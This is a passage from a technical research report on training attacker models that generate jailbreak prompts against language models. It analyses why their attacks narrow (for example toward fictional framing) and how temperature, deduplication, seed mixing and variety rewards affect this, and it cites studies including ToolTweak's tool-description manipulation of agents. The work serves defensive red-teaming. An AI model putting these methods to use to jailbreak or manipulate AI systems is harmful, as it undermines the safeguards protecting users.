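Tava can't separate the two remaining causes. Prompts like earlier successes may work better because their approach exploits a real weakness, or because the attacker has had more practice writing them. No one checked the judge's verdicts by hand, either. If the judge tends to mark replies to fictional prompts as harmful, the attacker would move toward fiction even if the replies were no more dangerous.

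The link from reward to later output is also unproven. Tava didn't measure whether an update raised the probability of the successful prompts it had trained on. In the three earlier runs, families that were over-represented among successes did not reliably grow in the next batch, with rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. The correlations in the new runs were between 0.30 and 0.65, but each figure comes from a single run.

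### Does retraining the target help?

At update 12, the attacker with a fixed target had kept half of its spread, and the attacker with a retrained target had kept nearly nine tenths. By update 24 they were about equally narrow. Tava concludes that retraining the target delays narrowing by about six updates in this setup but does not prevent it.

The estimated length of that delay is based on only one run per condition. The two runs had identical settings until the first target update, which came after the attacker's second update, but by then their spreads already differed (0.92 and 1.07). The attacker's first update was also far larger in the fixed-target run, which could have made narrowing start earlier in that run. The intervals that Tava reports cover variation between the 26 test requests, but not between runs.

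The three runs from the first study also had retrained targets, and their spread first fell below 0.75 at updates 10, 11 and 12, compared with update 10 for the fixed-target run. The six-update delay therefore comes from comparing the fixed-target run with one run that narrowed unusually slowly. At update 12, the three earlier runs still had 70% to 76% of their spread, while the fixed-target run had 50%, so retraining may well slow the decline, but probably by less than six updates.

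Retraining the target could plausibly have this effect because it tends to lower the success rate of whatever the attacker overuses, which gives less common attacks a chance to catch up. In the retrained-target run, fictional framing rose from 16% to 56% of the target's training data over the first six rounds, so the target was being trained against the attack the attacker used most.

Tava's data do not confirm this explanation. If retraining weakened the overused attacks, prompts similar to earlier successes should lose some of their advantage right after a target update. Their advantage was 14.1 points after a target update and 12.7 points when the target hadn't changed. The interval is consistent with a drop of at most about 3 points. Each target update took only about 12 optimizer steps, so the target may have changed too little for the effect to appear.

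Retraining the target might instead slow the attacker's learning overall. Between updates 7 and 12, the success rate of the attacker's training prompts was usually 3 to 11 points lower against the retrained target than against the fixed one. To separate slower progress from broader attacks, Tava compared the runs at similar success rates against the original target.

| Success against the original target | Spread kept, retrained target | Spread kept, fixed target |
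|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 50–60% | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 70% or more | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The retrained-target attacker was more varied even when it was equally successful, so slower progress alone doesn't explain the difference. But the first two rows are based on one to four evaluations per run, and the difference almost disappears in the last row.

These experiments probably understate what retraining can do in a pipeline such as MART, where the target's resistance to each round's attacks changes a lot. A stronger target could disrupt an overused attack family more thoroughly. It could also push the attacker onto a single new family, as in the earlier calculation, or leave it with too few successes to train on. Successes didn't run out in Tava's first three runs, where the share of training prompts that worked rose from about 4% to about 40%.

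### What carries over to success filtering

The most relevant finding for success filtering is that the successful prompts, which supervised fine-tuning would train on, were less varied than the attacker's output as a whole. In the three earlier runs, Tava compared the spread of the successful prompts with the spread of all valid prompts for the same requests. The successes were closer together in all 72 updates. In the three runs, their spread over the first three updates was 73%, 77% and 87% of the full set's. The new runs gave similar figures. The gap isn't a side effect of having few successes, because the average distance between prompts doesn't shrink just because there are fewer of them.

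Attackers probably narrow more slowly than they would if they copied their successes perfectly. With perfect copying, and successes that always had 80% of the spread of the previous batch, the spread would fall to 41% after four rounds and to less than 1% after 24. Tava's attackers kept more than half of their spread after 24 updates. Each update moved them only part of the way toward their successes, and they kept producing new variation.

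The number of updates can't be converted directly into rounds of success filtering. In the earlier runs, fictional framing made up 7% to 8% of all prompts over the first three updates and 11% to 18% of successes. A perfect round of success filtering would immediately raise its share of prompts to its share of successes. If its early advantage had lasted, it would have needed three to eight such rounds to reach the 41% to 74% it had at the end of the actual runs. This is only a rough indication that a few rounds could do as much as 24 of these updates, because a family's success was only weakly linked to its later share.

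The push against failures does not carry over. In updates 9 to 14, midway through the retrained-target run, prompts with the most common opening had positive training weights on average. From update 17, their average weight was close to zero, while prompts with other openings averaged between −0.12 and −0.18. By then, most prompts in a group shared the opening and succeeded often, which raised the group's average and made the weight of each failure more negative. The update was mainly making other openings less likely.

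Success filtering gives every successful prompt full weight, whatever its opening. In the retrained-target run, prompts with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time over updates 19 to 24, compared with 52% for the rest. If 85% of an attacker's prompts shared the opening, a perfect round of success filtering at those rates would raise the share only to 87%. Earlier, over updates 7 to 12, the rates were 35% and 21%, and four perfect rounds at those rates would raise an opening's share from 10% to 46%. Success filtering might therefore narrow the attacker's prompts quickly while one approach clearly works better, and more slowly once the alternatives are nearly as good. With small training sets, the remaining alternatives could still be lost by chance.

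GRPO also compares each prompt only with others written for the same request. If all 16 prompts succeed, or all fail, none of them affects the update. With success filtering, the attacker still trains on all 16 successes, so easy requests supply the most training data, as easy problems did for Wu and colleagues. The attacker could then keep specializing in approaches that suit easy requests, even after it has nothing left to learn from them.

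## What does the sampling temperature do?

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to make an attacker's prompts more varied, because it doesn't require changing the training method. The temperature also affects later rounds of training, since the attacker learns from the prompts it sampled. If a low temperature favors common prompts in one round, they become more common in the next.

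### Temperature and nucleus sampling

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities. As *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) explains, temperature $T$ divides the scores before the conversion:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}\;\propto\;p_i^{1/T},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability at a temperature of 1. A setting below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, and a setting above 1 evens the probabilities out. At 0, the model always picks the likeliest token.

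Nucleus sampling cuts off the unlikely tokens instead. The model samples only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.95. The table applies both methods to invented probabilities, in percent, for the first word of a question.

| First word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.3 | Nucleus 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 50 | 59.1 | 44.2 | 52.6 |
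| If | 30 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| Suppose | 15 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Imagine | 4 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Were | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0 |

Changing the temperature makes rare words rarer or more common but never removes them. Nucleus sampling removes two of the five words, so an attacker's training data would contain no questions that start with "Imagine".

### How a low temperature compounds

A calculation shows what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples. Suppose an attacker uses two equally successful families, one for 60% of its prompts and the other for 40%. Treat each family as a single prompt, apply the temperature to whole prompts, and assume that the attacker copies its samples perfectly. After $n$ rounds, the ratio between the families is

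$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/T^{\,n}}.$$

At a temperature of 1.0, the split between the two families stays at 60% to 40%, apart from random variation. At 0.7, the larger family grows to 64%, 70%, 77% and then 84% over four rounds. At 1.3, its share falls to about 54% after four rounds.

Success filtering multiplies each family's share by its success rate in every round, as in the earlier reweighting formula. Suppose the smaller family succeeds 22% of the time and the larger one 20%. At a temperature of 1.0, the larger family's share falls from 60% to 51% over four rounds. At 0.7, it rises to 73%, even though that family succeeds less often. At that temperature, the smaller family would have to succeed about 19% more often than the larger one to hold its share. A low temperature can therefore make an attacker keep writing whatever kind of prompt it wrote most at the start.

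Temperature matters much less when success rates differ widely. In the earlier example with four families, the most successful one ended with 88% of the prompts after four rounds at a temperature of 1.0. It would have ended with 90% at 0.7 and 82% at 1.3. The effective number of families would have been 1.4 at 0.7, 1.5 at 1.0 and 1.7 at 1.3, so raising the temperature does little to counter strong selection.

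These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size, because models apply temperature to one token at a time. Suppose two families are equally common, but prompts in one always start with the same word, while prompts in the other are equally likely to start with any of five words. Sampling the first word at temperature 0.7 would produce the first family 67% of the time and the second 33%. The outcome depends on how many ways each family can be worded, which the figures above don't take into account.

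### Retraining experiments without a filter

Two studies retrained models on their own output, sampled at different temperatures. Neither used a judge, so they test the compounding effect but not the effect of keeping only successful outputs.

In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026), a small neural network learned a ten-state process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network then generated 5,000 new steps at a temperature of 0.7 and trained again on all the data so far. As this cycle repeated over 5,000 generations, the learned process drifted toward one in which each state has only one possible next state.

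They repeated the procedure with a small language model trained on novels. Its loss on other books rose about 90 times as fast per generation at a temperature of 0.7 as at 1.0. When they accumulated the data, the model declined very little at 1.0 but still declined at 0.7. This qualifies the earlier evidence for accumulation because, as Benati and colleagues point out, existing analyses of it fix the temperature at 1.

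Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) measured variety more directly in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They had two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, continue Wikipedia passages, then trained the next generation on the continuations. The table compares the original model's output with the output after nine generations of retraining. A higher Self-BLEU means the texts are more alike. MAUVE measures how closely the texts resemble human writing, with a maximum of 100.

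| Model and setting | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, temperature 1.0 | 24.1 → 6.8 | 90.2 → 7.2 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.9 | 33.5 → 54.6 | 94.2 → 22.7 |
| GPT-2, nucleus 0.95 | 28.2 → 26.9 | 91.0 → 57.4 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 1.0 | 37.7 → 33.3 | 91.3 → 83.8 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 46.2 → 61.6 | 91.5 → 21.7 |
| SmolLM2, nucleus 0.95 | 42.4 → 60.9 | 94.4 → 67.4 |
| Human text | 42.9 | 100 |

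At a temperature of 0.9, the texts became much more alike, and a separate measure of variety within each text fell by about 70% for both models. At 1.0, the texts didn't become more alike, but GPT-2's ended up far more varied than human writing and almost nothing like it. Nonsense scores as varied on word-overlap measures, so a high score for an attacker sampled at a high temperature means little unless its prompts also work.

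### The cost of a higher temperature

A higher sampling temperature makes a mistake more likely at every token, and longer prompts have more tokens where one can occur. Suppose a prompt has 60 tokens and one bad token ruins it. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being bad, 94% of prompts have no bad tokens, but if the chance is 1%, only 55% do.

*ToolTweak* (2025) reports problems at both low and high temperatures. Its attacker rewrites the description of a software tool so that AI agents will choose that tool. In preliminary runs at a temperature of 0, the attacker kept producing the same description. At 0.7 and above, it followed instructions less well and broke the required format, so the researchers settled on 0.5. They prompted this attacker without retraining it, and the temperature at which these failures begin probably varies a lot between models. In Tava's first three runs, the attackers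 sampled at 1.0, and after training at most 2.9% of their test prompts were invalid.

Simple checks can remove some bad prompts before they reach the target. Perez and colleagues discarded anything without a question mark and kept sampling until they had enough valid questions. A check like this can't detect fluent but off-topic prompts, so the judge has to reject those based on the target's replies.

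Suppose 10% of an attacker's well-formed prompts succeed, and the judge's only mistake is to count 5% of the replies to malformed prompts as successes. If 3% of 1,000 prompts are malformed, the attacker trains on 97 real successes and one or two false ones. If a higher temperature raises the malformed share to 30%, the attacker trains on 70 real successes and 15 false ones. The second training set is also smaller, and smaller sets are more likely to lose a rare family of attacks by chance. A higher temperature could therefore reduce the variety it was meant to protect.

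### Published settings

Ge and colleagues report a temperature of 0.7 and nucleus sampling at 0.9 for MART. Both settings favor common wording, so MART's attacker would probably have tended toward a narrower range of prompts even if every family of attacks had worked equally well. Ge and colleagues varied the temperature only for the target's answers in the last round, when they needed more safe replies to train on. Perez and colleagues used nucleus sampling at 0.95 for their attacker, which excludes fewer unlikely tokens.

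Tava sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and the attackers' prompts still became less varied, so a neutral temperature isn't enough to prevent this under reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues lowered their attacker's temperature over five rounds and reported its success rate but not how varied its prompts were.

The word "temperature" can also refer to how strongly developers favor the best prompts when choosing examples, which doesn't affect how randomly the attacker writes. For few-shot prompting, Perez and colleagues picked earlier questions with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and $T$ was 1/10. A question with $r=0.9$ was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with $r=0.1$, compared with 2.2 times as likely if $T$ had been 1.

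### Adjusting the temperature between rounds

The best temperature may change as training goes on. In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied models that train on their own solutions to problems, which applies success filtering to reasoning. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics for nine rounds at a fixed temperature of 1.0. When they kept every solution with the right answer, the variety of equations in the correct solutions fell sharply. At the same temperature, variety held up when they also scored each step and dropped solutions with low scores.

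B-STaR chooses a new temperature and a new cutoff for these scores before each round. It tries many combinations on 600 training problems and keeps the one with the highest average balance score. For one problem, this score is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of solutions that pass the filter, $n'$ is the number of different correct ones among them, and $n^*$ is the number wanted per problem, which was 6 in the mathematics experiments. If two solutions pass and both are correct, the score is 0.33. If eight pass and six different ones are correct, it is 0.75.

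The chosen temperature was 0.5 in the first round, 0.8 in the second, and between 0.9 and 1.1 from the third round on. Zeng and colleagues explain that a weak model needs a low temperature to find correct solutions at all, while a stronger one needs a higher temperature to keep its solutions varied. The table shows percent accuracy on two sets of math problems.

| Settings | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
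|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature of 1.0 and fixed cutoff | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| Adjusted temperature, fixed cutoff | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Adjusted temperature and cutoff | 53.8 | 27.8 |
| Temperature of 1.1 and a looser cutoff in every round | 40.4 | 18.2 |

The run in the last row used B-STaR's final settings from the start and did worse than the standard fixed settings. So the benefit came from changing the settings over time, and starting at a high temperature was harmful. B-STaR's gains were smaller with a newer 8-billion-parameter model, at 1.9 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH.

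Developers could use the same method for attackers, but a yes-or-no judge would simplify the score. Every prompt that passes counts as a success, so the score would depend only on the number of distinct successes per request, up to a limit. It would also count prompts that the judge passed by mistake. The best schedule might differ too, because success becomes rarer over time against a target that keeps learning, whereas Zeng and colleagues' model got better at a fixed set of problems.

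### Testing temperature in attacker training

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) varied the temperature while training an attacker with reinforcement learning. The attacker was a small GPT-2 model that added a few words to unfinished movie reviews, trying to make another GPT-2 model continue them with toxic text. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to as much as 2.0 made the attacker's prompts more varied, but even at 2.0 they were much less varied than those of an attacker trained at 0.7 with an added reward for new prompts. More recent tests are hard to find, and this result may not hold for today's much larger attackers.

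To compare temperatures under success filtering, researchers could start several copies of one attacker from the same seed prompts and train them at sampling temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 against the same fixed target and judge. Each copy would need at least four rounds, because narrowing may not appear in the first, and each temperature would need at least three runs to show how much results vary by chance. Tava's follow-up is a useful example of the shared starting point.

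The comparison would also have to control for several things that could look like effects of temperature:

- **Selection.** A second set of attackers would train on random samples of their own prompts, with no filter. If the attackers at 0.7 narrow in both sets and those at 1.0 narrow only with the filter, then low temperature and selection each cause narrowing independently.
- **Training set size.** Hotter attackers may have fewer successes, so every attacker should train on the same number of prompts. The number of attempts needed to collect them would then measure the cost of heat.
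- **The temperature used for testing.** All the trained attackers should write their test prompts at the same temperature. Otherwise the hotter ones would look more varied just because of how they were sampled.
- **The target's own temperature.** *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that with a higher target temperature, fewer prompts had no chance of working. The success rate for single attempts changed little in one test, but repeating each prompt and counting the best result gave very high success rates. The target should therefore keep one setting throughout, with the same number of replies per prompt.

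Comparing three temperatures and two kinds of training data, with three runs of each combination, takes 18 training runs. Measuring the spread of the attacks' embeddings and the effective number of attack families would show whether the attacks had become less varied. People would also need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts at each temperature. Repeating the experiment with a target that retrains every round would show whether the best temperature changes as successes become scarce.

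## What do removing duplicates and mixing in other prompts do?

Besides adjusting the temperature, which changes what the attacker writes, developers can change which prompts it trains on. They can remove successes that repeat one another, which slows the spread of common attacks, or add prompts from other sources, which keeps rare attacks in the training set. Ge and colleagues tested neither method in MART, and the best measurements come from models that solve mathematics problems. For attackers, the four-family example shows only the direction of each effect. Its families A to D start with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the prompts and succeed 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, respectively.

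### Exact and near copies

Success filtering adds a prompt to the training set every time it succeeds, so a question that works 20 times counts 20 times. If developers remove exact copies, it counts once. For a prompt that the attacker writes with probability $p$ and that succeeds with probability $s$, the expected number of copies from $n$ attempts falls from $nps$ to

$$1-(1-ps)^n.$$

Removing exact duplicates cuts a prompt's expected number of successful copies from 20 to 1, but from 0.1 only to 0.095. It therefore matters when the attacker repeats prompts word for word and does almost nothing when it paraphrases. If every prompt from family D is worded differently, D still makes up 88% of the prompts after four rounds.

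Developers can also remove near copies, which are prompts whose embeddings are closer together than some cutoff. At Tava's cutoff, keeping one prompt from each group of near copies would have removed at most a fifth of the trained attackers' test prompts, and probably closer to a tenth. Most of the remaining prompts would still have used the same few approaches, mainly fictional framing. The training batches had 16 prompts per request instead of eight, so they may have contained somewhat more near copies.

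Embedding distance misses this kind of repetition partly because it also depends on the prompts' topics. If an attacker uses the same fictional frame for two different requests, the prompts' embeddings differ because the requests are different.

### Distinct solutions in mathematics

In mathematics it is easier to tell when two texts are the same. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on human solutions to school mathematics problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each training question at a temperature of 0.7. They discarded the wrong solutions and kept one for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the human solutions plus the ones they kept. This is a single round of success filtering with duplicates removed.

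| Model | Correct solutions per question | Distinct solutions per question | Accuracy with human solutions only (%) | Accuracy with sampled solutions added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.8 | 5.19 | 41.6 | 47.5 |
| Llama 13B | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0 | 49.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.6 | 5.29 | 50.0 | 54.8 |
| Llama 33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6 | 54.5 |

The largest model was right most often but found the fewest distinct solutions, and it was the only one that didn't benefit from the extra training data. Yuan and colleagues think it had largely memorized the human solutions. At a temperature of 1.0, it produced slightly fewer correct solutions (82.4) but more distinct ones (4.77).

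They also trained models on every correct solution, including duplicates. Accuracy was similar, and removing duplicates gave better results for three of the four models while taking much less training time. About nine tenths of the smaller models' correct solutions were therefore redundant as training data. But the comparison covers one round and measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether removing duplicates would keep a model's output varied over several rounds.

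Each time the number of samples from one model doubled, the number of distinct solutions grew by only about a third. At that rate, 400 samples would give roughly 9 distinct solutions, while pooling 100 samples from each of four models gave 12.84. Training on that pool raised Llama 7B's accuracy to 49.3%. Models trained on the pool also found more distinct solutions to new questions than models trained on their own samples. This supports pooling prompts from several attackers, although attackers may not differ from one another as much as these models did.

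*Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions* (2022) gives another reason to remove duplicates. It trains a model on its own correct programs, some of which differ from earlier ones only in spacing, comments or pointless steps such as multiplying by 1.0. The model would learn to write more of these variants if they stayed in the training set, so the researchers compare the programs' structure instead of their text, and limit how many lines a program can have relative to the reference solution. An attacker model could similarly learn to add filler text if that made its prompts look different enough to pass a similarity check.

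### Choosing a cutoff

A similarity cutoff that suits one encoder may be useless with another. In Tava's follow-up, the untrained attacker's prompts for the same request had an average similarity of 0.79. After training, the average was about 0.89 in the runs at the normal learning rate. A cutoff of 0.95 is above both averages, so it removes only the closest pairs. Kwon and colleagues used 0.7 to count clusters. With Tava's encoder, that cutoff would probably treat most of the untrained attacker's prompts for a request as duplicates.

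A more reliable way to choose the cutoff for duplicates would be to have people judge whether pairs of prompts use the same approach, then pick the cutoff that best matches their judgments. The cutoff would need rechecking in later rounds because prompts tend to get longer, which changes their embedding distances. This is a suggestion, and its effect on attacker training is unknown.

Any cutoff will miss some repetition. Yun and colleagues found that attackers could score well on embedding distance while most of their prompts fell into a few harm categories. They therefore added a measure that gives two prompts a distance of 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't. The average over all pairs is the chance that two random prompts belong to different categories. For the four families, this average would fall from 0.70 at the start to about 0.21 after four rounds of success filtering.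 But their harm categories, like those in MultiBreak, describe topics rather than approaches.

### Caps per seed and per family

Developers can limit how many successes from one seed prompt or one family they include in the training set, instead of looking for copies. The table shows the ideal attacker after four rounds under different rules.

| Rule for the training set | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | D (%) | Average success (%) | Effective number of families |
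|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every success | 0.1 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 87.9 | 37.5 | 1.5 |
| No family may exceed half | 0.4 | 4.3 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 29.5 | 2.4 |
| One success per seed, ten attempts each | 3.6 | 18.7 | 43.9 | 33.8 | 24.3 | 3.2 |
| Same number from every family | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 18.8 | 4.0 |

A cap of one half protects only two families in the long run. Once D reaches the cap, A, B and C share the other half, and C eventually makes up nearly all of it. Protecting all four would require a cap of one quarter.

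Keeping only **one success per seed** weakens selection because extra successes no longer count. With ten attempts, a seed from family D has a 99% chance of at least one success, compared with 40% for a seed from family A, so D's advantage is about 2.5 to 1 per round instead of 8 to 1. This assumes that each success becomes a seed for the next round, as in MART, and that new prompts stay in their seed's family. But a seed can never have more than one successor, so 1,000 seeds would shrink to about 290 successes after four rounds. The cap also doesn't prevent an attacker from using the same approach for every seed, as Tava's attackers increasingly did.

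**Taking equal numbers of successes from every family** removes all selection between families. The average success rate rises from 13% to about 19% in the first round and then stays there. This method also discards most of the data. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 12 from family A and about 100 from family D would succeed, so taking an equal number from each family would leave about 50 of the 190 or so successes. Developers could keep all the successes and give those from A more weight, but the attacker would then train heavily on about a dozen prompts and might memorize them.

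Real data are harder to balance. In the last three updates of Tava's first three runs, 5,616 prompts succeeded, but two of the seven families had at most a handful of them. Taking equal numbers from all seven would leave almost nothing to train on. Cutting the larger families down to the size of the fourth largest, about 430 prompts, would keep a third of the successes and raise the effective number of families in the training set from 3.0 to about 4.7. The result would depend on Tava's automatic labels, which assign each prompt to a single family even if it combines several approaches. A cap on family size also doesn't stop the prompts within a family from becoming less varied.

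Removing prompts can't bring back a family that has no successes left, so even with caps, a rare family can still disappear by chance.

One option is to make more attempts where the model is failing. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) does this for mathematics. The model first writes its most probable solution to each problem. If that solution is wrong, the method splits it into steps and samples deliberately different versions of some of them. Among problems the first attempt failed on, it solved 37% more than ordinary sampling did with the same number of finished solutions. It cost 39% more per attempted problem but an estimated 30% less per accepted solution. The equivalent for an attacker would be to sample varied prompts for requests that haven't yet produced a success.

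### Mixing in the original seed prompts

Adding the original seeds to every training set gives each family a minimum share. If $L$ is the share of the training data that comes from the seeds, an attacker that fits its data perfectly follows

$$p_{t+1}(x)=L\,p_0(x)+(1-L)\,\frac{p_t(x)\,s(x)}{\bar s_t},$$

where $p_0$ is the mix of prompts among the seeds and $\bar s_t$ is the attacker's average success rate. The second term can't be negative, so no family can fall below $L$ times its starting share. With $L$ at 20%, family A always keeps at least 8% of the prompts.

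The mix stops changing when each family gains as much from the seeds as it loses to selection. Setting $p_{t+1}=p_t$ gives

$$p^*(x)=\frac{L\,p_0(x)}{1-(1-L)\,s(x)/\bar s^*},$$

where $\bar s^*$ is the success rate at which the shares add up to 1. The table shows where the four families settle.

| Share of seeds (%) | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | D (%) | Average success (%) | Effective number of families |
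|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 87.5 | 36.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 75.2 | 32.9 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 40.5 | 22.8 | 3.8 |

Mixing in 20% seed prompts lowers the attacker's success rate by about 7 percentage points and preserves all four families. The attacker takes more than four rounds to stabilize. After round four, family D makes up 66% of the prompts, the success rate is 31%, and the effective number of families is 2.7.

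The seeds in this calculation include ones that fail, so part of the attacker's training teaches it to write prompts that don't work. Developers could run the seeds against the original target and add only the successful ones. With 20% successful seeds in the mix, the attacker would settle at a success rate of 34.7% and an effective number of 2.05, so filtering the seeds would slightly raise the success rate and reduce variety a little.

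Too many seed prompts would limit the attacker. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one attacker only on existing collections of harmful prompts, without feedback from the target. Targets trained on its prompts withstood 55.8% of the test attacks on average, compared with 81.5% for targets trained on prompts from a plain reward-maximising attacker.

The argument for including a small share of seeds is based on the calculation and on the earlier result that generative models kept more variety when real data stayed in the training set. The figures for $L$ depend on the invented success rates, so they don't show the best value for a real attacker.

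### Freshly written prompts

Seeds can only protect families their writers thought of. New prompts, written each round by people or another model, can introduce families that neither the seeds nor the attacker has.

Whether a new family then spreads depends on its success rate. Apart from what the new prompts add, the update multiplies a family's share by $(1-L)s/\bar s$ each round, so the family grows without further additions only if $s$ is greater than $\bar s/(1-L)$. With 20% new prompts and an average success rate of 33%, this requires a success rate above 41%. If 5% of the new prompts belonged to a family E that succeeds 60% of the time, E would start at 1% of the attacker's prompts and reach about 7% after four rounds. A new family that succeeds 20% of the time would stay at about 2%, but the attacker would still use it against the target.

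Writing prompts by hand is expensive, and a language model could do it instead. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had a language model generate a varied list of goals for the attacker, each with its own instructions and reward. The attacks were considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods, but the researchers also rewarded the attacker for differing from its past attempts, so the improvement doesn't come from the new goals alone. The goals also differ from added training prompts, because the attacker was meant to pursue them rather than imitate them.

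### Ordinary instruction data

MART mixes in instruction data to preserve the attacker's general conversational ability, which could be useful if developers later want to steer it toward a neglected kind of attack.

Adding instruction examples doesn't change the mix of attacks that a perfectly fitted attacker would write, because the examples teach it to respond to ordinary requests, while its attacks are responses to requests for adversarial prompts. After four rounds, 88% of its attacks would still be in family D. In a real neural network, the extra data may slow the attacker's drift, but Ge and colleagues didn't report how varied its prompts were with and without the examples.

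### All earlier successes

Accumulation can protect families that the attacker discovered and the seeds never contained. In the four-family example with a fixed target, it gives almost the same result after four rounds as mixing in 20% seeds. The results differ later because accumulation doesn't guarantee any family a minimum share. Once D dominates, a family that works half as often as D loses half its share each time the number of rounds quadruples, compared with about half every round under replacement.

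Accumulating successes has a drawback if the target keeps learning, because the old ones stop working. The table compares the attackers after round four in the earlier case where the target learns to resist family D after the first round.

| Training data | Share of D (%) | Average success (%) | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest successes only | 1.4 | 18.8 | 1.5 |
| All successes so far | 15.2 | 14.7 | 3.1 |

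The accumulating attacker keeps twice as many families but spends 15% of its prompts on attacks that now rarely work.

Developers could test old successes against the current target and discard those that fail, but one test per prompt is too few. A prompt from family A that works 5% of the time would fail that test 95% of the time, even if the target hadn't changed. Repeating the test every round would keep filtering the stored prompts for success, which would bring back the narrowing that accumulation was meant to slow. Discarding a prompt only after, say, 20 failures in a row would be safer. A prompt that works 5% of the time would then have a 36% chance of removal, while one that works 40% of the time would almost never be removed.

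In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used the accumulated successes of an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They first trained the attacker with a generative flow network and stored the prompts it wrote during training. They kept prompts that scored high enough with the judge and, to check that they read naturally, had a high enough probability under the original language model. They then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it on these prompts, all weighted equally. This fine-tuning step is success filtering with accumulation, and it took less than 5% of the total training time.

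Lee and colleagues added the second stage because the first was hard to tune. If the reward favored harmful replies too strongly, the attacker tended to write odd prompts that exploited the classifier's mistakes. If it favored natural language too strongly, the prompts didn't work. They report that the final attacker's prompts were more varied and more effective than those from the methods they compared it with.

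Collecting successful prompts can't add attacks that the attacker never found. Yun and colleagues kept the same final fine-tuning step but changed how they collected the prompts. Each time they trained the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far, they reset the attacker to its original weights and emptied its replay buffer, the store of earlier prompts and rewards that it learns from. The rewards in the buffer were out of date because they came from the previous version of the target. They kept the successful prompts from every round in a separate collection and fine-tuned the attacker on all of them at the end.

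Targets trained on prompts from Lee and colleagues' method withstood 91.0% of the test attacks on average, compared with 99.7% for targets trained on this attacker's prompts. Variety increased from round to round and leveled off after about five rounds. The extra training of the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of about 22 and a half hours.

These results suggest that developers could avoid the trade-off by training the attacker on current rewards and saving old successes for later. But Yun and colleagues changed the target, the attacker's weights and the buffer together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Their attackers also explored with reinforcement learning before the final fine-tuning. An attacker trained only by success filtering would need to find new attacks by sampling from its original weights, and it would have few successes to add if the target resisted most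 of those attacks.

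## Is a reward for variety needed?

No study seems to have compared success filtering with and without a reward for variety, so the evidence is indirect. In reinforcement learning, such a reward usually makes attacks more varied, but it can destabilize training, and some of the added variety is superficial. The closest evidence on supervised fine-tuning suggests that an attacker can stay varied while training only on successful attacks, provided those attacks come from a source other than its own increasingly narrow output.

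### Adding a reward for variety

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to train a GPT-2 attacker to make a larger GPT-2 model write toxic text. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the reply was toxic with the average embedding distance between prompts in the same batch. Two attackers trained this way drew toxic replies 31% of the time on average, while under 1% of the target's unprompted text was toxic. Without the distance term, the attacker wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none drew a toxic reply.

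This failure differs from the one in Tava's runs, where the reward was success alone and the attackers became narrower but much more successful. Success filtering would discard prompts that never work, so it couldn't reinforce this kind of collapse unless the judge made mistakes. Such mistakes may have contributed here. One classifier supplied the reward and another measured the final toxicity, so the attacker may have learned to exploit errors in the reward classifier.

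A distance term within a batch doesn't stop an attacker from repeating the same varied batch. Hong and colleagues instead compared each new prompt with every prompt the attacker had written earlier in training. The reward was higher for prompts that shared few word sequences with earlier ones and had distant embeddings, so an attack's reward fell each time the attacker repeated it. On the movie-review task, the attacker succeeded about as often as one trained without these rewards, but its prompts were more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also succeeded more often, which the researchers attribute to better exploration. A bonus for random token choices made little difference by itself.

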